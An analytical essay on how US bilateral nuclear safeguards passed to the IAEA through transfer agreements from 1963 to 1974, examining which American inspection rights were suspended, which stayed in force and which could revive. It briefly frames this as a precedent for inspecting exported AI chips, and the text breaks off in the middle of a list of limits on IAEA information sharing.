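# Fallback inspection rights in US nuclear safeguards transfer agreements, and their use for AI chips

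## How American inspections passed to the IAEA

In the 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over US inspections of the nuclear reactors and fuel that the United States had supplied to other countries. The United States, the recipient country and the IAEA signed a transfer agreement for each handover. These agreements suspended, but did not cancel, the American inspection rights, so the United States could not use them while the IAEA did the inspections. If IAEA safeguards stopped applying to an item, the American rights over that item would revive, which is why they are called fallback rights.

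When the United States handed its inspections over to the IAEA, it had to decide what to keep under its own control. A government that let an international body inspect the advanced chips it exports would have to make the same decision.

### What the inspectors checked

Safeguards are the records, reports and inspections that check whether nuclear material and equipment stay in peaceful use. They are needed because a power reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a government can put into a bomb. Research reactors are much smaller, but in the 1960s they often ran on uranium enriched highly enough to be used directly in a weapon.

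Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear programme, explained how safeguards work in a paper that Congress printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings volume *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). Safeguards detect diversion, meaning the removal of material to military use, but do not physically stop it. They prevent it only to the extent that a government fears the consequences of being caught. The AEC staff admitted that no system could give complete certainty, except perhaps one in which the inspecting body ran the plant itself.

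Each recipient country reported on the nuclear material it held, and the AEC first compared these reports with its own records. Because a government that meant to cheat would keep false records, inspectors also visited the sites. The AEC usually asked the American embassy to notify the host country about three weeks before a visit. At a research reactor, the inspectors counted the fuel elements, checked serial numbers against the shipping documents, and scanned some elements with a gamma-ray instrument to confirm the enrichment. They usually could not measure the fuel inside a running core directly, and had to infer it from power readings, cooling-water temperatures and control rod settings. The spent fuel could be fully analyzed only when a reprocessing plant dissolved it.

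### Inspection by the supplier

The United States at first had nothing abroad to inspect, because in 1946 Congress barred cooperation with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared that enforceable international safeguards were in place. President Eisenhower reversed this policy in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and Congress made the new policy law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), explains that the United States had to sign an agreement for cooperation with a recipient before supplying it with a reactor or enriched uranium. These agreements are now often called 123 agreements, after the section of the Act that authorises them. The recipient had to promise peaceful use and accept safeguards to back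 the promise.

The United States signed the first of these agreements in 1955 and had more than twenty by 1960. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, who chaired the subcommittee on the subject, reported in June 1965 that the United States had sold or leased nuclear material worth $117.5 million under agreements with 37 countries by the end of 1964.

AEC inspectors carried out the first inspections, since the IAEA did not exist when the programme began. Safeguards that the supplier applies itself are called bilateral safeguards. The 1955 agreements covered only research reactors and small quantities of uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, and they gave the United States little beyond a right to look at the reactor and the fuel from time to time. The AEC staff thought this adequate for goods of so little military value. From 1956, broader agreements covering power reactors gave the United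 States much wider powers, centred on access at all times to the places and data that inspectors needed.

Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the Joint Committee in April 1965 that bilateral inspection had been an interim measure from the start. Without it, Atoms for Peace would have had to wait until an international inspectorate was ready. As early as 1956, American negotiators put a clause into the agreements under which the two governments would consult about turning safeguards over to an international atomic energy agency. The IAEA did not exist until its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in July 1957.

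### The IAEA and its Board

The IAEA's Board of Governors makes the important decisions about safeguards. It also controls the Director General, who runs the staff, including the inspectors. The General Conference, in which all member states sit, can ask for reports and make recommendations. In the mid-1960s the Board had 25 seats, according to *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (Willrich, 1966). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada held permanent seats in practice. Complicated rules distributed the others to balance East against West and countries with nuclear technology against those without it, with perhaps some tilt towards the West and the technology holders. Unlike the UN Security Council, the Board gives no member a veto.

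An inspector who found a violation could only report it to the Director General, who would take it to the Board. If the Board found non-compliance, it would call on the state to correct it, and the Board would report the non-compliance to the IAEA's members and the United Nations. If the state did not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board could cut off assistance, call for the return of the supplied goods, and suspend the state's membership rights.

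The Statute allows safeguards to begin in three ways. The IAEA may supply the goods or assistance itself, in which case safeguards are compulsory; Finland, Mexico, Yugoslavia, Pakistan and the Congo had come under inspection this way by 1965. A state may volunteer its own facilities. Or two states with a bilateral arrangement may jointly ask the IAEA to apply safeguards to it, which is how the American inspections passed to the IAEA. The IAEA also needed its own rules before it could inspect anyone. The Board adopted a first set in January 1961 for reactors below 100 thermal megawatts, despite many negative votes, and extended it to larger reactors in February 1964.

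### The transfers, 1963 to 1965

From 1961 to 1963, the Kennedy administration debated whether to persuade or coerce recipients into accepting the IAEA, and chose persuasion as a general rule.

Japan was the first country to make the transfer. Representatives of the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the agreement in Vienna on 23 September 1963, and it took effect on 1 November. The text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963). In the preamble, the two governments recalled their shared view that the IAEA should take over safeguards "as soon as practicable". Japan promised not to use the American-supplied items for any military purpose, and the United States promised the same for plutonium and similar material that Japan produced with those items and sent to America. The IAEA promised to apply its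 safeguards to everything on an inventory, which it would keep up to date and send to both governments every three months. The two governments would jointly notify the IAEA of each new shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival, and the goods would go on the inventory unless the IAEA replied within thirty days that it could not apply safeguards to them. The United States agreed to suspend its own safeguards rights over an item for as long as the item stayed on the inventory.

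The agreement ran for four years. A February 1968 addendum to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963) contains a protocol extending it.

When Seaborg appeared in April 1965, the United States had concluded transfer agreements for twelve countries: Japan, Norway, Greece, Austria, the Philippines, Vietnam, Argentina, Portugal, Thailand, Iran, the Republic of China (Taiwan) and South Africa. An agreement for Israel brought the total to thirteen by the end of June, by Willrich's count. Britain had signed similar agreements covering its exports to Denmark and Japan, and in September 1965 the Board approved one for Canadian exports to Japan.

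The AEC used renewals to press countries to accept IAEA inspection. When an agreement for cooperation ran out, the AEC would extend it only for short periods while it was still trying to persuade the country. Israel was one such case. It had at first intended to let its agreement lapse and buy its enriched uranium through the IAEA, but in December 1964 it told Washington that it would rather keep buying directly from the United States and would still accept IAEA safeguards. It got a ten-year extension. Charles Thomas of the State Department told the committee that inspection had to move to the IAEA but that supply could stay bilateral if the recipient wished. The agreement for cooperation stayed in force alongside the transfer agreement, except for any provisions the parties had suspended.

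Some governments resisted because, as Gore put it, they saw IAEA inspection as a mark of second-class citizenship in the nuclear world. India, for example, was willing to have American inspectors at its planned Tarapur power station but objected to international ones. Partly in response, the United States had put several of its own reactors under IAEA inspection. From 1964 these included the Yankee power reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts, which could make more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. By April 1965 the IAEA had inspected Yankee three times, twice without warning, the last time by sending a single Argentine inspector who turned up at the plant one morning.

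### The case for handing over

Seaborg's official reasons were uniform standards, objectivity and efficiency. He argued that no country alone could guard against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that every supplier would have to ask for consistent and credible safeguards. The AEC staff paper warned more bluntly that the whole system would be in danger if suppliers competed by offering buyers lighter inspection. The Soviet Union, for example, had made a point of not asking for explicit safeguards when it gave other countries nuclear assistance, Willrich noted, ostensibly out of respect for their sovereignty, although it did support the IAEA's system from 1963. With a common inspectorate and common rules, buyers and sellers would at least no longer bargain over who did the inspecting.

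On objectivity, Seaborg said only that multilateral control would be more objective than bilateral control. Gore told the American Nuclear Society that inspections had cast the United States as a policeman, and that the IAEA could do the same work with less injury to national pride. Bilateral inspections also had a practical weakness, because they went through the American embassy. At the April hearing, Gore asked what would happen to the safeguards on a small American-supplied reactor in Indonesia if the two countries broke off relations, as newspapers were predicting. An AEC inspector had accounted for all of the reactor's enriched uranium, about three kilograms, in January. Seaborg could say only that the highest levels of government were studying the question.

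The efficiency argument is plausible in a case like Japan's, where one IAEA inspectorate could replace American, British and Canadian teams. The United States also stood to save money, since the IAEA paid for its inspections in Japan and the United States contributed about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. But in 1965 the efficiency was mostly a forecast. The IAEA had inspected twenty-odd facilities in about eleven countries, nearly all of them small research reactors, and by the State Department's count it had nine authorised inspectors. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA and a chief architect of the policy, told the committee that the real test would come over the next four or five years, with the big power plants. Seaborg was also addressing a committee that already favoured IAEA inspection. The Joint Committee had refused to support the Tarapur station until India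 accepted it.

### Why a supplier would want insurance

Seaborg's prepared statement did not mention the rights that the United States had kept, so the motive must be inferred, but it is fairly clear. American reactors and fuel remained just as useful for weapons after the transfer, while the arrangement for monitoring them had become less secure in several ways. Any party could end the Japanese agreement on six months' notice. The IAEA Board, on which the United States held one of twenty-five seats, now made findings of non-compliance. Washington also lost its direct access to inspection results. When Representative Melvin Price asked whether the United States would receive complete reports on IAEA inspections in Israel, Thomas answered, "That is not the intention." The Board would receive the information it needed, and the United States would see that information as a Board member. The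 inspectorate was also young, short of accountants, and unproven on large plants. If it failed or withdrew, a supplier that had cancelled its own rights would have to negotiate new ones with a government that might no longer want inspectors, whereas a supplier that had only suspended its rights would still hold them, at no expense. The AEC staff believed that rights of access make safeguards more effective even when nobody is exercising them, provided that an active inspectorate keeps alive the possibility of using them.

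## Which American rights were suspended and which stayed in force

Each transfer agreement suspended the American rights in one short section. In section 5 of the agreement with Israel, signed in Vienna on 18 June 1965 and printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1966), the United States agreed to suspend its rights "to apply safeguards" under Article VI of its agreement for cooperation with Israel. The suspension covered materials, equipment and facilities "while they are listed in the inventory for Israel". The two governments also agreed that their other rights and obligations towards each other would not change, whether these came from the rest of Article VI or from elsewhere in the agreement for cooperation.

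The United States suspended only its rights to call for records and reports and to send inspectors, and only for items on the inventory. American inspectors could still demand to see a fuel element that was not on the inventory, even if it was identical to one that was.

The most important provision left in force was Israel's promise of peaceful use, which it made twice. In the transfer agreement, Israel promised not to use any item on the inventory for a military purpose while the agreement lasted. Its promise in the agreement for cooperation did not depend on the inventory, so it still bound Israel when an item was removed. Section 5 specifically preserves the obligations under paragraph B of Article VII, most likely because that paragraph contains the peaceful-use guarantee. Any American right of return also stayed in force.

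The IAEA got its own rights of access when Israel signed the transfer agreement, and its inspectors worked under IAEA rules. It did not inherit the American rights or exercise them on Washington's behalf.

The two governments could put American goods on the Israeli inventory only if the goods fell within the scope of the IAEA's safeguards system. The agreement defines that scope by the 1961 rules, which cover reactors below 100 thermal megawatts, the nuclear material related to them, and small research facilities. The 1964 extension to larger reactors would apply in Israel only if all three parties agreed. If the United States had sold Israel a large power reactor before they agreed, American inspectors would have kept their full rights over it.

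Section 6 of the Iran agreement of 4 March 1969, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1969), is almost the same as the Israeli clause, but it names no article. It suspends the American rights to apply safeguards wherever they appear in the agreement for cooperation. It defines that agreement to include any new one that replaces it, so the suspension would carry over if Washington and Tehran negotiated a replacement. The Israeli clause refers to the 1955 agreement as amended up to April 1965, so a wholly new agreement would probably have needed a new clause.

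### How items got on and off the inventory

The inventory was part of the agreement. The IAEA sent copies to both governments every three months under the Israel and Japan agreements, and every twelve months under the Iran agreement. Either government could also request a copy at any time and get it within about two weeks. The United States needed these copies to know which of its rights it could use.

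The first entries in the inventory came from a list that the two governments drew up together. The Israel agreement took effect only when the IAEA accepted this list, on 15 June 1966, almost a year after the signing. Until then, the United States could fully use its inspection rights. Iran had already been under IAEA safeguards since an earlier transfer agreement of December 1964, so in 1969 the IAEA carried the existing items over to the new inventory.

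Later shipments followed the Japanese timetable. Joint notice was normally due within two weeks of arrival, and the IAEA then had thirty days to list the goods or turn them down. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in lots of up to a ton could be reported quarterly instead. Under the Iran agreement, the IAEA could also say when, or on what conditions, it could safeguard goods it had turned down. Until it could safeguard them, the goods stayed off the inventory and American rights over them continued.

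Plutonium needed a different rule because it was produced in the reactor rather than imported. Israel had to include plutonium produced with American goods in its routine safeguards reports, and the IAEA would list it when the report arrived. But the agreement treated the plutonium as listed from the moment of production. This closed the gap between production and reporting, but it also suspended American rights over plutonium that Israel had not yet reported. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered plutonium that Israel deliberately hid, since it could be read as depending on a report that eventually arrives. If the parties disagreed about the quantity, the IAEA's calculation would stand until they reached agreement.

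The inventory also had a subsidiary part, which listed other plants that held American material. If Israel moved American fuel into a laboratory it had built itself, the laboratory was listed for as long as the fuel was there. Under the stricter Iran agreement, Iran could move such material into a plant new to the inventory only after the IAEA had accepted the plant.

When goods on the inventory went back to the United States, the IAEA deleted them from it. Plutonium and similar material produced in Israel instead moved to a separate American inventory, and the United States promised not to use anything on that inventory for military purposes. It could, however, place an equal amount of the same type of material under safeguards as a substitute, and IAEA inspectors would then have access only to that material.

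Goods could also go to a third country, and the IAEA gained more say over these transfers over time. Under the 1963 agreement with Japan, printed by "The World and Japan" Database, the IAEA would delete the goods if its own safeguards followed them, or if they came under other, broadly similar safeguards acceptable to Japan and the United States. The Israel agreement also required the IAEA's acceptance of the other safeguards, but only for material produced in the recipient's reactors. By 1969, the Iran agreement required its acceptance for all the goods. The transfer ended the suspension, but this did little for Washington, because its inspection rights under the agreement for cooperation with Iran were rights against Iran, and the goods had left.

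An item could also be removed from the inventory while it was still in the country. Under the Iran agreement, Iran could replace American-supplied material with an equivalent amount of its own if the IAEA agreed. The IAEA would then delete the original from the inventory and safeguard the substitute. As worded, the agreement would revive American rights over the original, even though nobody had broken any rule.

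### Fuel for the reactor at Nahal Soreq

Israel's American-supplied research reactor at Nahal Soreq has a thermal power of 5 megawatts. Israel could ask the IAEA to exempt reactors below 3 megawatts from safeguards, so this one was too large to qualify and belonged on the main part of the inventory.

If a shipment containing 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had arrived on 1 March 1967, the two governments would normally have had until 15 March to notify the IAEA. If the notice had reached Vienna that day, the IAEA would have had until 14 April to list the fuel. American rights over the fuel could have stayed active for up to 44 days.

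On 20 March, for example, an American inspector could have demanded to see the new fuel elements in storage, but not the older ones already on the inventory or the reactor itself. If the operators had loaded the new fuel on 10 March, the inspector would have had a right to check that fuel but not the reactor holding it. The AEC usually gave about three weeks' notice of a visit, which would have used up nearly half of the window. I doubt that anyone in Washington planned to use it.

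The window ensures that either the IAEA or the United States always has a right to inspect the fuel. The expected maximum was 44 days, but the window could last longer, because the two-week limit for the joint notice applied only "normally" and the thirty days ran from the day the IAEA received the notice. Israel would have gained nothing by delaying the notice, since the American rights would also have lasted longer.

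The safeguards that replaced the American rights depended on how much material Israel held. The agreement used the inspection procedures in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961). Under those procedures, a country with no more than 1 kilogram of fully enriched uranium, or its equivalent, had to send only one routine report a year and received no routine inspections, though the IAEA could make a special inspection if something went wrong. Israel would therefore have received routine inspections if it held 3 kilograms, but if it held 900 grams, the United States would have suspended its own right to visit in exchange for an annual report.

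### Exempted material in the Iran agreement

The Iran agreement divides the inventory into three categories. Category I covers the American-supplied items, the plutonium produced with them, and other nuclear material used in them. Category II covers facilities while they contain Category I items. Category III covers nuclear material that would normally be in Category I but that the IAEA does not inspect, because it has exempted the material from safeguards or temporarily suspended them.

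The United States suspended its rights over anything "listed in the Inventory", and Category III is part of the inventory. Under that wording, neither the IAEA nor the United States could inspect the exempted material.

*The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) sets out the IAEA's rules for exempting material from its safeguards. A country could ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, along with 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes each of thorium and the most depleted uranium. To count enriched uranium towards the 1-kilogram limit, the IAEA multiplied its weight by the enrichment if that was 20 per cent or more, and by five times the square of the enrichment if it was lower. For example, 10 kilograms enriched to 10 per cent counted as 10 × 5 × 0.1², or half a kilogram. The IAEA also exempted plutonium from any reactor that made no more than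 100 grams of it a year. That exemption had no cumulative limit, so one small reactor could have built up a kilogram of exempt plutonium in ten years.

These rules do not resolve the puzzle, because inventory categories do not appear in their provisions on exemption, suspension and termination. The categories come from the transfer agreement, so the answer must be found there.

The wording favours the view that the American rights were suspended. The suspension clause refers only to "the Inventory", but when the drafters meant only Category I, as in the rule on transfers to third countries, they wrote "Category I of the Inventory". They also had a good reason to keep exempted material in the Inventory, since Iran's promise in the transfer agreement not to use material for military purposes applied only while the material was listed there.

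The clause's purpose supports the opposite reading. The United States suspended its inspections because the IAEA was taking them over, but the IAEA took over no inspections of exempted material. Any party could request arbitration under the agreement, and a tribunal might well have accepted this argument. The suspension for Category III looks more like a side effect of using one list for two purposes than something the negotiators wanted.

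The practical stakes were modest. The exemptions covered much less than the 8 or so kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA now counts as enough for a bomb, and Iran remained bound by its peaceful-use promise in the agreement for cooperation. Still, a recipient only had to ask for the general exemption to get it, and Washington had no veto.

Category III also included material on which the IAEA had suspended safeguards while the material was away for processing or testing. Iran could obtain this suspension for spent fuel sent for reprocessing by placing substitute material under safeguards. The IAEA would then have listed both the substitute and the original, and American rights over both would have stayed suspended. Under the Israel agreement, however, a substitute for plutonium produced in Israel replaced the original on the inventory, so the original was open to American inspection.

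### Japan, Portugal and South Africa

The agreements with Portugal and South Africa, both signed in February 1965, contain the same suspension clause as the Israeli agreement except for the article numbers (United Nations *Treaty Series*, 1967).

| Agreement | American rights suspended | Other rights expressly preserved | Exempted small quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1963 | All rights under Article IX | No | On the inventory |
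| Portugal, February 1965 | Right to apply safeguards under Article VI | Yes | On the inventory |
| South Africa, February 1965 | Right to apply safeguards under Article X | Yes | Off the inventory |
| Israel, June 1965 | Right to apply safeguards under Article VI | Yes | On the inventory |
| Iran, 1969 | Right to apply safeguards under any article | Yes | On the inventory, in Category III |

The Japanese clause is the broadest. It suspended every right that Article IX gave the United States over a listed item, whether or not the right concerned inspection. If Article IX included a power to demand the goods back, the clause suspended that too. Japan and the United States did not add a sentence preserving their other rights, but rights outside Article IX probably stayed in force because nothing in the transfer agreement dealt with them.

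The text of the Japan agreement in "The World and Japan" Database also has a more serious flaw. If the Board found that the IAEA could not apply safeguards to an item, the IAEA's duty to inspect it stopped, but the item stayed on the inventory. Read literally, the agreement would have kept the American rights suspended just when the United States needed them. The 1965 agreements fixed this by removing such items from the inventory.

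Newly produced Japanese plutonium, on the other hand, was briefly open to both American and IAEA inspection. The Japan agreement treated new plutonium as subject to IAEA safeguards from production, but suspended the American rights only once the plutonium counted as listed, which happened when Japan's report arrived. The later agreements ended this overlap.

South Africa's agreement is the only one of the five that avoids the puzzle over exempted material. The 1961 rules left small quantities outside safeguards, including up to 200 grams of plutonium or fully enriched uranium. Portugal's agreement put such material on the inventory but excused the IAEA from inspecting it. South Africa and the United States instead agreed to tell the IAEA about the material without listing it, so the American rights over it stayed active. That seems the better solution, but the Israel agreement, signed less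 than four months later, went back to the Portuguese wording.

### The protocols under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required member countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, wherever it came from. A country with a transfer agreement would then have been under two sets of IAEA safeguards for the same American fuel. To avoid this, the three parties signed a protocol that suspended the transfer agreement itself.

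The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1974) contains Iran's protocol, signed on 19 June 1973. The protocol took effect on 15 May 1974, the same day as Iran's NPT safeguards agreement, because a single notification from Iran brought both into force. It suspends the transfer agreement "during the time and to the extent" that the NPT safeguards agreement is in force and the IAEA is applying the safeguards in it. The suspension would therefore end if Iran shut the inspectors out, even if the NPT safeguards agreement remained in force.

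If NPT safeguards stopped, the arrangements would most naturally revive in this order:

1. The transfer agreement would come back into operation. The IAEA would again have to safeguard the listed American items, and the American rights over those items would remain suspended.
2. If the IAEA could not carry out those safeguards either, and the Board made a finding to that effect, the items would come off the inventory and the American rights would revive.

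The words "to the extent" allow a partial revival. If Iran barred inspectors from one reactor and admitted them everywhere else, the transfer agreement would revive for that reactor alone. The protocol does not require a Board decision at the first step, although the parties could easily disagree about whether the IAEA was still applying safeguards. The first step might achieve little in practice, because a government that had expelled inspectors working under the NPT would probably not readmit them under an older agreement.

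The protocol also leaves a legal question open. The American promise not to inspect is a section of the transfer agreement. If the whole agreement is suspended, then on a literal reading the promise is suspended too, and American inspectors would have regained their rights on 15 May 1974. The parties almost certainly did not intend this, since they were trying to reduce duplicate safeguards, but the protocol has no sentence keeping the American rights suspended.

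Neither the transfer agreement nor the protocol suspended American rights over goods that the United States supplied after that date, though the two governments may have dealt with the matter in the agreement for cooperation. The clause in section 6 suspended rights only over listed items. Once the transfer agreement was suspended, the two governments no longer had to notify the IAEA of new shipments under it, so new goods would not have gone on the old inventory.

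The transfer agreement was to last as long as the agreement for cooperation, though any party could end it earlier on six months' notice. For plutonium and similar material produced in Iran with American goods, however, it would continue until the IAEA had properly ended safeguards on the material.

The protocol also protected Iran's promise to the United States not to put American goods to any military use, which the NPT did not. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but permits some other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactor fuel, and lets a country withdraw material from safeguards for them. The protocol required Iran to satisfy both the IAEA and the United States, before any such withdrawal, that the material was not covered by the promise and that no American material, equipment or facilities were involved.

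Israel never joined the NPT, so it had no such protocol, and its transfer agreement remained the only basis for IAEA inspection of its American goods. The 1965 agreement was due to expire on 4 April 1975. The three parties replaced it with a new agreement dated the same day, which they extended by a protocol of 7 April 1977, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between of 4 April 1975* (1977).

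## What would bring the American rights back

Apart from routine changes to the inventory, three events could revive the American rights while the recipient still had the goods. The Board could find that the recipient had broken the transfer agreement and had not corrected the breach, or that the IAEA was unable to apply safeguards for some other reason. Any of the three parties could also end the agreement. The United States could revive its rights on its own only by ending the agreement, and it had to give six months' notice.

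### If the recipient broke the agreement

Section 15 of the Israel agreement, in the text that the IAEA published, deals with violations. Together with the IAEA's Statute, it put these steps between a violation and the return of American inspectors:

1. After receiving the inspectors' report, the Board found that Israel had not complied and called on it to remedy the failure "forthwith".
2. Israel had a "reasonable time" to correct the failure fully.
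3. If Israel did not, the IAEA's duty to apply safeguards lapsed for as long as the Board determined that the IAEA could not apply them effectively.
4. The items that the IAEA could no longer safeguard left the inventory, and the American rights over them revived.

The agreement set no number of days for any of this. The Board judged when a reasonable time had passed, and the IAEA had to tell both governments promptly about each determination.

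A finding of non-compliance did not revive the American rights by itself, because the IAEA also had to be unable to do its work. Suppose Israel had moved some American fuel to a military laboratory and refused to bring it back, but had still let IAEA inspectors into the reactor. The Board could have reported Israel to the United Nations and cut off assistance. But because the IAEA could still have inspected the reactor, it would have stayed on the inventory, and American inspectors would have had no right to inspect it.

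The United States would still have had other remedies. Most of its agreements for cooperation let it end the agreement after a violation and demand its goods back, according to *Assessment of U.S. and International Controls Over the Peaceful Uses*, a 1976 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. If the agreement with Israel followed this pattern, the United States could have asked for the whole reactor back even while it could not inspect it.

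If a government had shut the IAEA out completely, neither the IAEA nor the United States could have inspected during the reasonable time, which would have lasted as long as the Board was willing to wait. The IAEA would have had a right of entry but no way to use it, and the United States had promised not to use its own right during that time. Under the rules for new shipments, at least one of them always had a right to inspect that it could use.

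The Board could also have had trouble deciding what counted as a violation, because before 1975 a government could have offered a legal defence for a test that used American fuel. Israel had promised not to use the goods to further "any military purpose". In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, with material that reportedly came from a reactor outside safeguards, and GAO noted that some countries did not think the military-purpose promise ruled out such explosions. The Director General told the Board in February 1975 that it did, according to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989). Israel, the United States and the IAEA settled the point for their own agreement with the *Protocol Prolonging the Agreement* (1977), which expressly bans the use of any listed item for a nuclear explosive device.

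Few people expected the Board to get that far. In *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, Willrich thought the procedure was unlikely to be needed in the foreseeable future, both because sanctions were politically sensitive and because a state was unlikely to accept safeguards unless it meant to honour them. The second reason is not very convincing, because the Israel agreement was to run for almost ten years and governments can change their minds sooner than that.

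Ten years later, a State Department official told GAO that members would find it extremely difficult to agree in advance on what a violation was, how to verify it, or which sanctions fitted it. Most governments wanted to decide case by case. GAO replied that if the IAEA could already recognise a violation, its members should be able to agree on a definition. GAO was treating the problem as technical, but the official was probably right that governments were unwilling to commit themselves. That unwillingness made it hard for a supplier to predict when the Board would act.

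### If the IAEA could not do its work

Section 5 of the Israel agreement gave the Board a quicker route. An item left the inventory if the Board simply determined, "pursuant to Section 15(a) or otherwise", that the IAEA was unable to apply safeguards to it. Because of the words "or otherwise", the Board could have done this in one meeting, without finding a violation, calling for a remedy or waiting.

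The IAEA might have been unable to work for reasons that were nobody's fault, such as a war or a new type of plant that its rules did not cover. It might also have run short of staff. At the end of 1975 it had 45 inspectors for about 300 facilities, according to the State Department's comments on the GAO report.

The Board could have used the same route against a government that locked its inspectors out, which would have avoided the gap in which nobody could inspect. It would also have been easier diplomatically, since the governors would have had to agree only that the inspectors could not get in, not that a fellow member had cheated.

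The Israeli wording, however, required the IAEA to be unable to apply safeguards, which is a narrow test. An inspectorate that visited on schedule but could not reconcile the operator's figures was still applying safeguards, at least on the ordinary meaning of the words. Under section 7 of the 1969 agreement with Iran, as the IAEA published it, an item left the inventory "automatically" if for any reason the Board determined that the IAEA was unable to ensure that nobody was using the item for a military purpose. That covers inspections that take place but cannot rule out military use, which is close to what a worried supplier would mean by inadequate safeguards.

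The Board still had to make the decision under both texts. American officials could raise the matter and argue their case, but the United States had only one vote on a Board that had grown to 34 members by 1976. If the other governors thought the IAEA was doing well enough, the item stayed on the inventory.

The Board could also reverse its decision. Once it determined that the IAEA could apply safeguards again, the item went back on the inventory and the American rights were suspended again. The United States could not veto this, so an American team could have spent months arranging its first visit and then lost the right to make it.

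A change in the recipient's standing at the IAEA was not enough to bring the American rights back. The IAEA expelled the Republic of China (Taiwan) in December 1971, the same month that Taiwan's new transfer agreement with the United States and the IAEA took effect. GAO found five years later that the agreement was still in force and that the IAEA was still carrying it out. The Board evidently did not think Taiwan's loss of membership made the IAEA unable to work there, so the American rights would have stayed suspended.

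### If a party gave notice

Under section 27 of the Israel agreement, the United States, Israel or the IAEA could give six months' notice without stating a reason or getting the others' consent. This was the only one of the three events with a fixed timetable, which the parties could change by agreement.

The main drawback for the United States was that notice ended the whole agreement. Washington could not withdraw one reactor and leave the rest. If American officials thought the IAEA was doing a poor job, they could replace it but could not add American inspectors to the IAEA's, because the IAEA's rights under the agreement would have ended the day the American rights returned. They would also have given the recipient six months' warning, during which the IAEA would have kept inspecting in the way they had objected to.

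Notice of termination was more useful to the United States when the recipient gave it. If Israel had ended the safeguards agreement to get rid of IAEA inspectors, the American promise not to inspect would have ended too, and Israel would have faced American inspectors instead. The United States could fall back on its own inspections only while the agreement for cooperation was in force, because its inspection rights came from that agreement.

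The Iran agreement made notice less useful to the United States, because notice did not end the agreement for plutonium produced in Iran. The plutonium in spent fuel stays mixed with the remaining uranium until a reprocessing plant separates them, so American inspectors would have had rights over the uranium in a fuel rod but not over the plutonium in the same rod. This would have made little difference at the reactor, where an inspector counting the rods would count both materials. After reprocessing, the United States would have had no right to inspect the separated plutonium, which is the material a bomb-maker would want.

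This kind of clause was fairly new. According to Willrich, the first was in the 1965 transfer agreement between Britain, Denmark and the IAEA. In 1973 the Board went further and agreed that in new agreements of this type, the parties' rights and obligations should continue after termination, for both the nuclear material supplied and any produced, until the IAEA had ended safeguards on it. The Board wanted more uniform agreements, and the change stopped a recipient from ending IAEA safeguards on the material by giving notice. But the American promise to keep its rights suspended would also continue, so under such an agreement the United States could not have revived its rights over the material on its own.

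### Why the Board's decisions applied during a dispute

Arbitration under the Israel agreement could be slow to start. In a dispute involving all three parties, each named one arbitrator, and those three elected two more. If a party failed to name its arbitrator within thirty days, any party could ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so. If the three arbitrators then failed to elect the other two within another thirty days, the President could appoint them. A government could therefore have stalled the appointments for about two months, and the agreement set no deadline for the ruling.

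Under Section 22, when the Board decided that the IAEA was unable to apply safeguards, or that a government had not complied, the parties had to carry out the decision immediately if the Board said so in the decision. The arbitrators could still overturn it later. If the Board's decisions had waited for the arbitrators, a government that shut out the IAEA could have kept the Americans out as well by starting a dispute, because the reactor would have stayed on the inventory until the ruling.

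The agreement does not state the reason for this rule, but nuclear material can disappear before a tribunal is formed, and the IAEA followed the same approach in its later agreements. Its 1981 safeguards agreement with Egypt under the NPT let the Board call for urgent action, without waiting for a dispute to end, when this was essential to verify that nobody had diverted nuclear material.

Section 22 covered only Board decisions under section 6, on new shipments, or section 15, on violations. On a literal reading, it did not cover a decision under the words "or otherwise" in section 5. Such a decision still took the item off the inventory, but the arbitrators could issue interim orders on matters outside section 22, so Israel could have asked them to put the item back while they considered the case. The Board could have avoided that risk by acting under section 6 or 15, but this would have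 been slower.

The Iran agreement removed the problem. Under section 30, the Board could give immediate effect to any of its decisions on carrying out the agreement, except purely financial ones. The agreement also left out the arbitrators' power to issue interim orders.

None of this helped a government that acted on its own judgment. If the United States had announced that IAEA safeguards were inadequate and sent its own inspectors, the recipient could have refused to admit them and asked for arbitration. No rule would have made the American view binding in the meantime.

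### What the IAEA could tell American inspectors

American inspectors returning after several years would have needed to know what to look for. The AEC had its old records and shipping documents, and Washington received regular copies of the inventory. But the AEC would not have known what IAEA inspectors had found on their visits.

Under section 19 of the Israel agreement, the IAEA could not share what it had learned, except for summarized information about the inventory, without the consent of the government concerned. It could give specific details to its own staff and the Board, but only as far as they needed them for safeguards. If Israel had violated the agreement, the United States would have needed Israel's consent to see any evidence beyond what American officials saw as Board members.

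The 1969 Iran agreement added an exception. When an item left the inventory because the IAEA could not safeguard it, the IAEA "may, at the request of the other Government", hand over the information it had about the item, so that the other government could exercise its rights effectively. This could have saved American inspectors a great deal of work, because working out how much plutonium a reactor has made requires its operating history, and the IAEA would have had the operator's reports and its own calculations.

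The clause had three important limits:

- The IAEA was free to refuse, because the word is "may".
- The information came only after the item had left the inventory, so it could not help Washington persuade the Board that the IAEA was failing.
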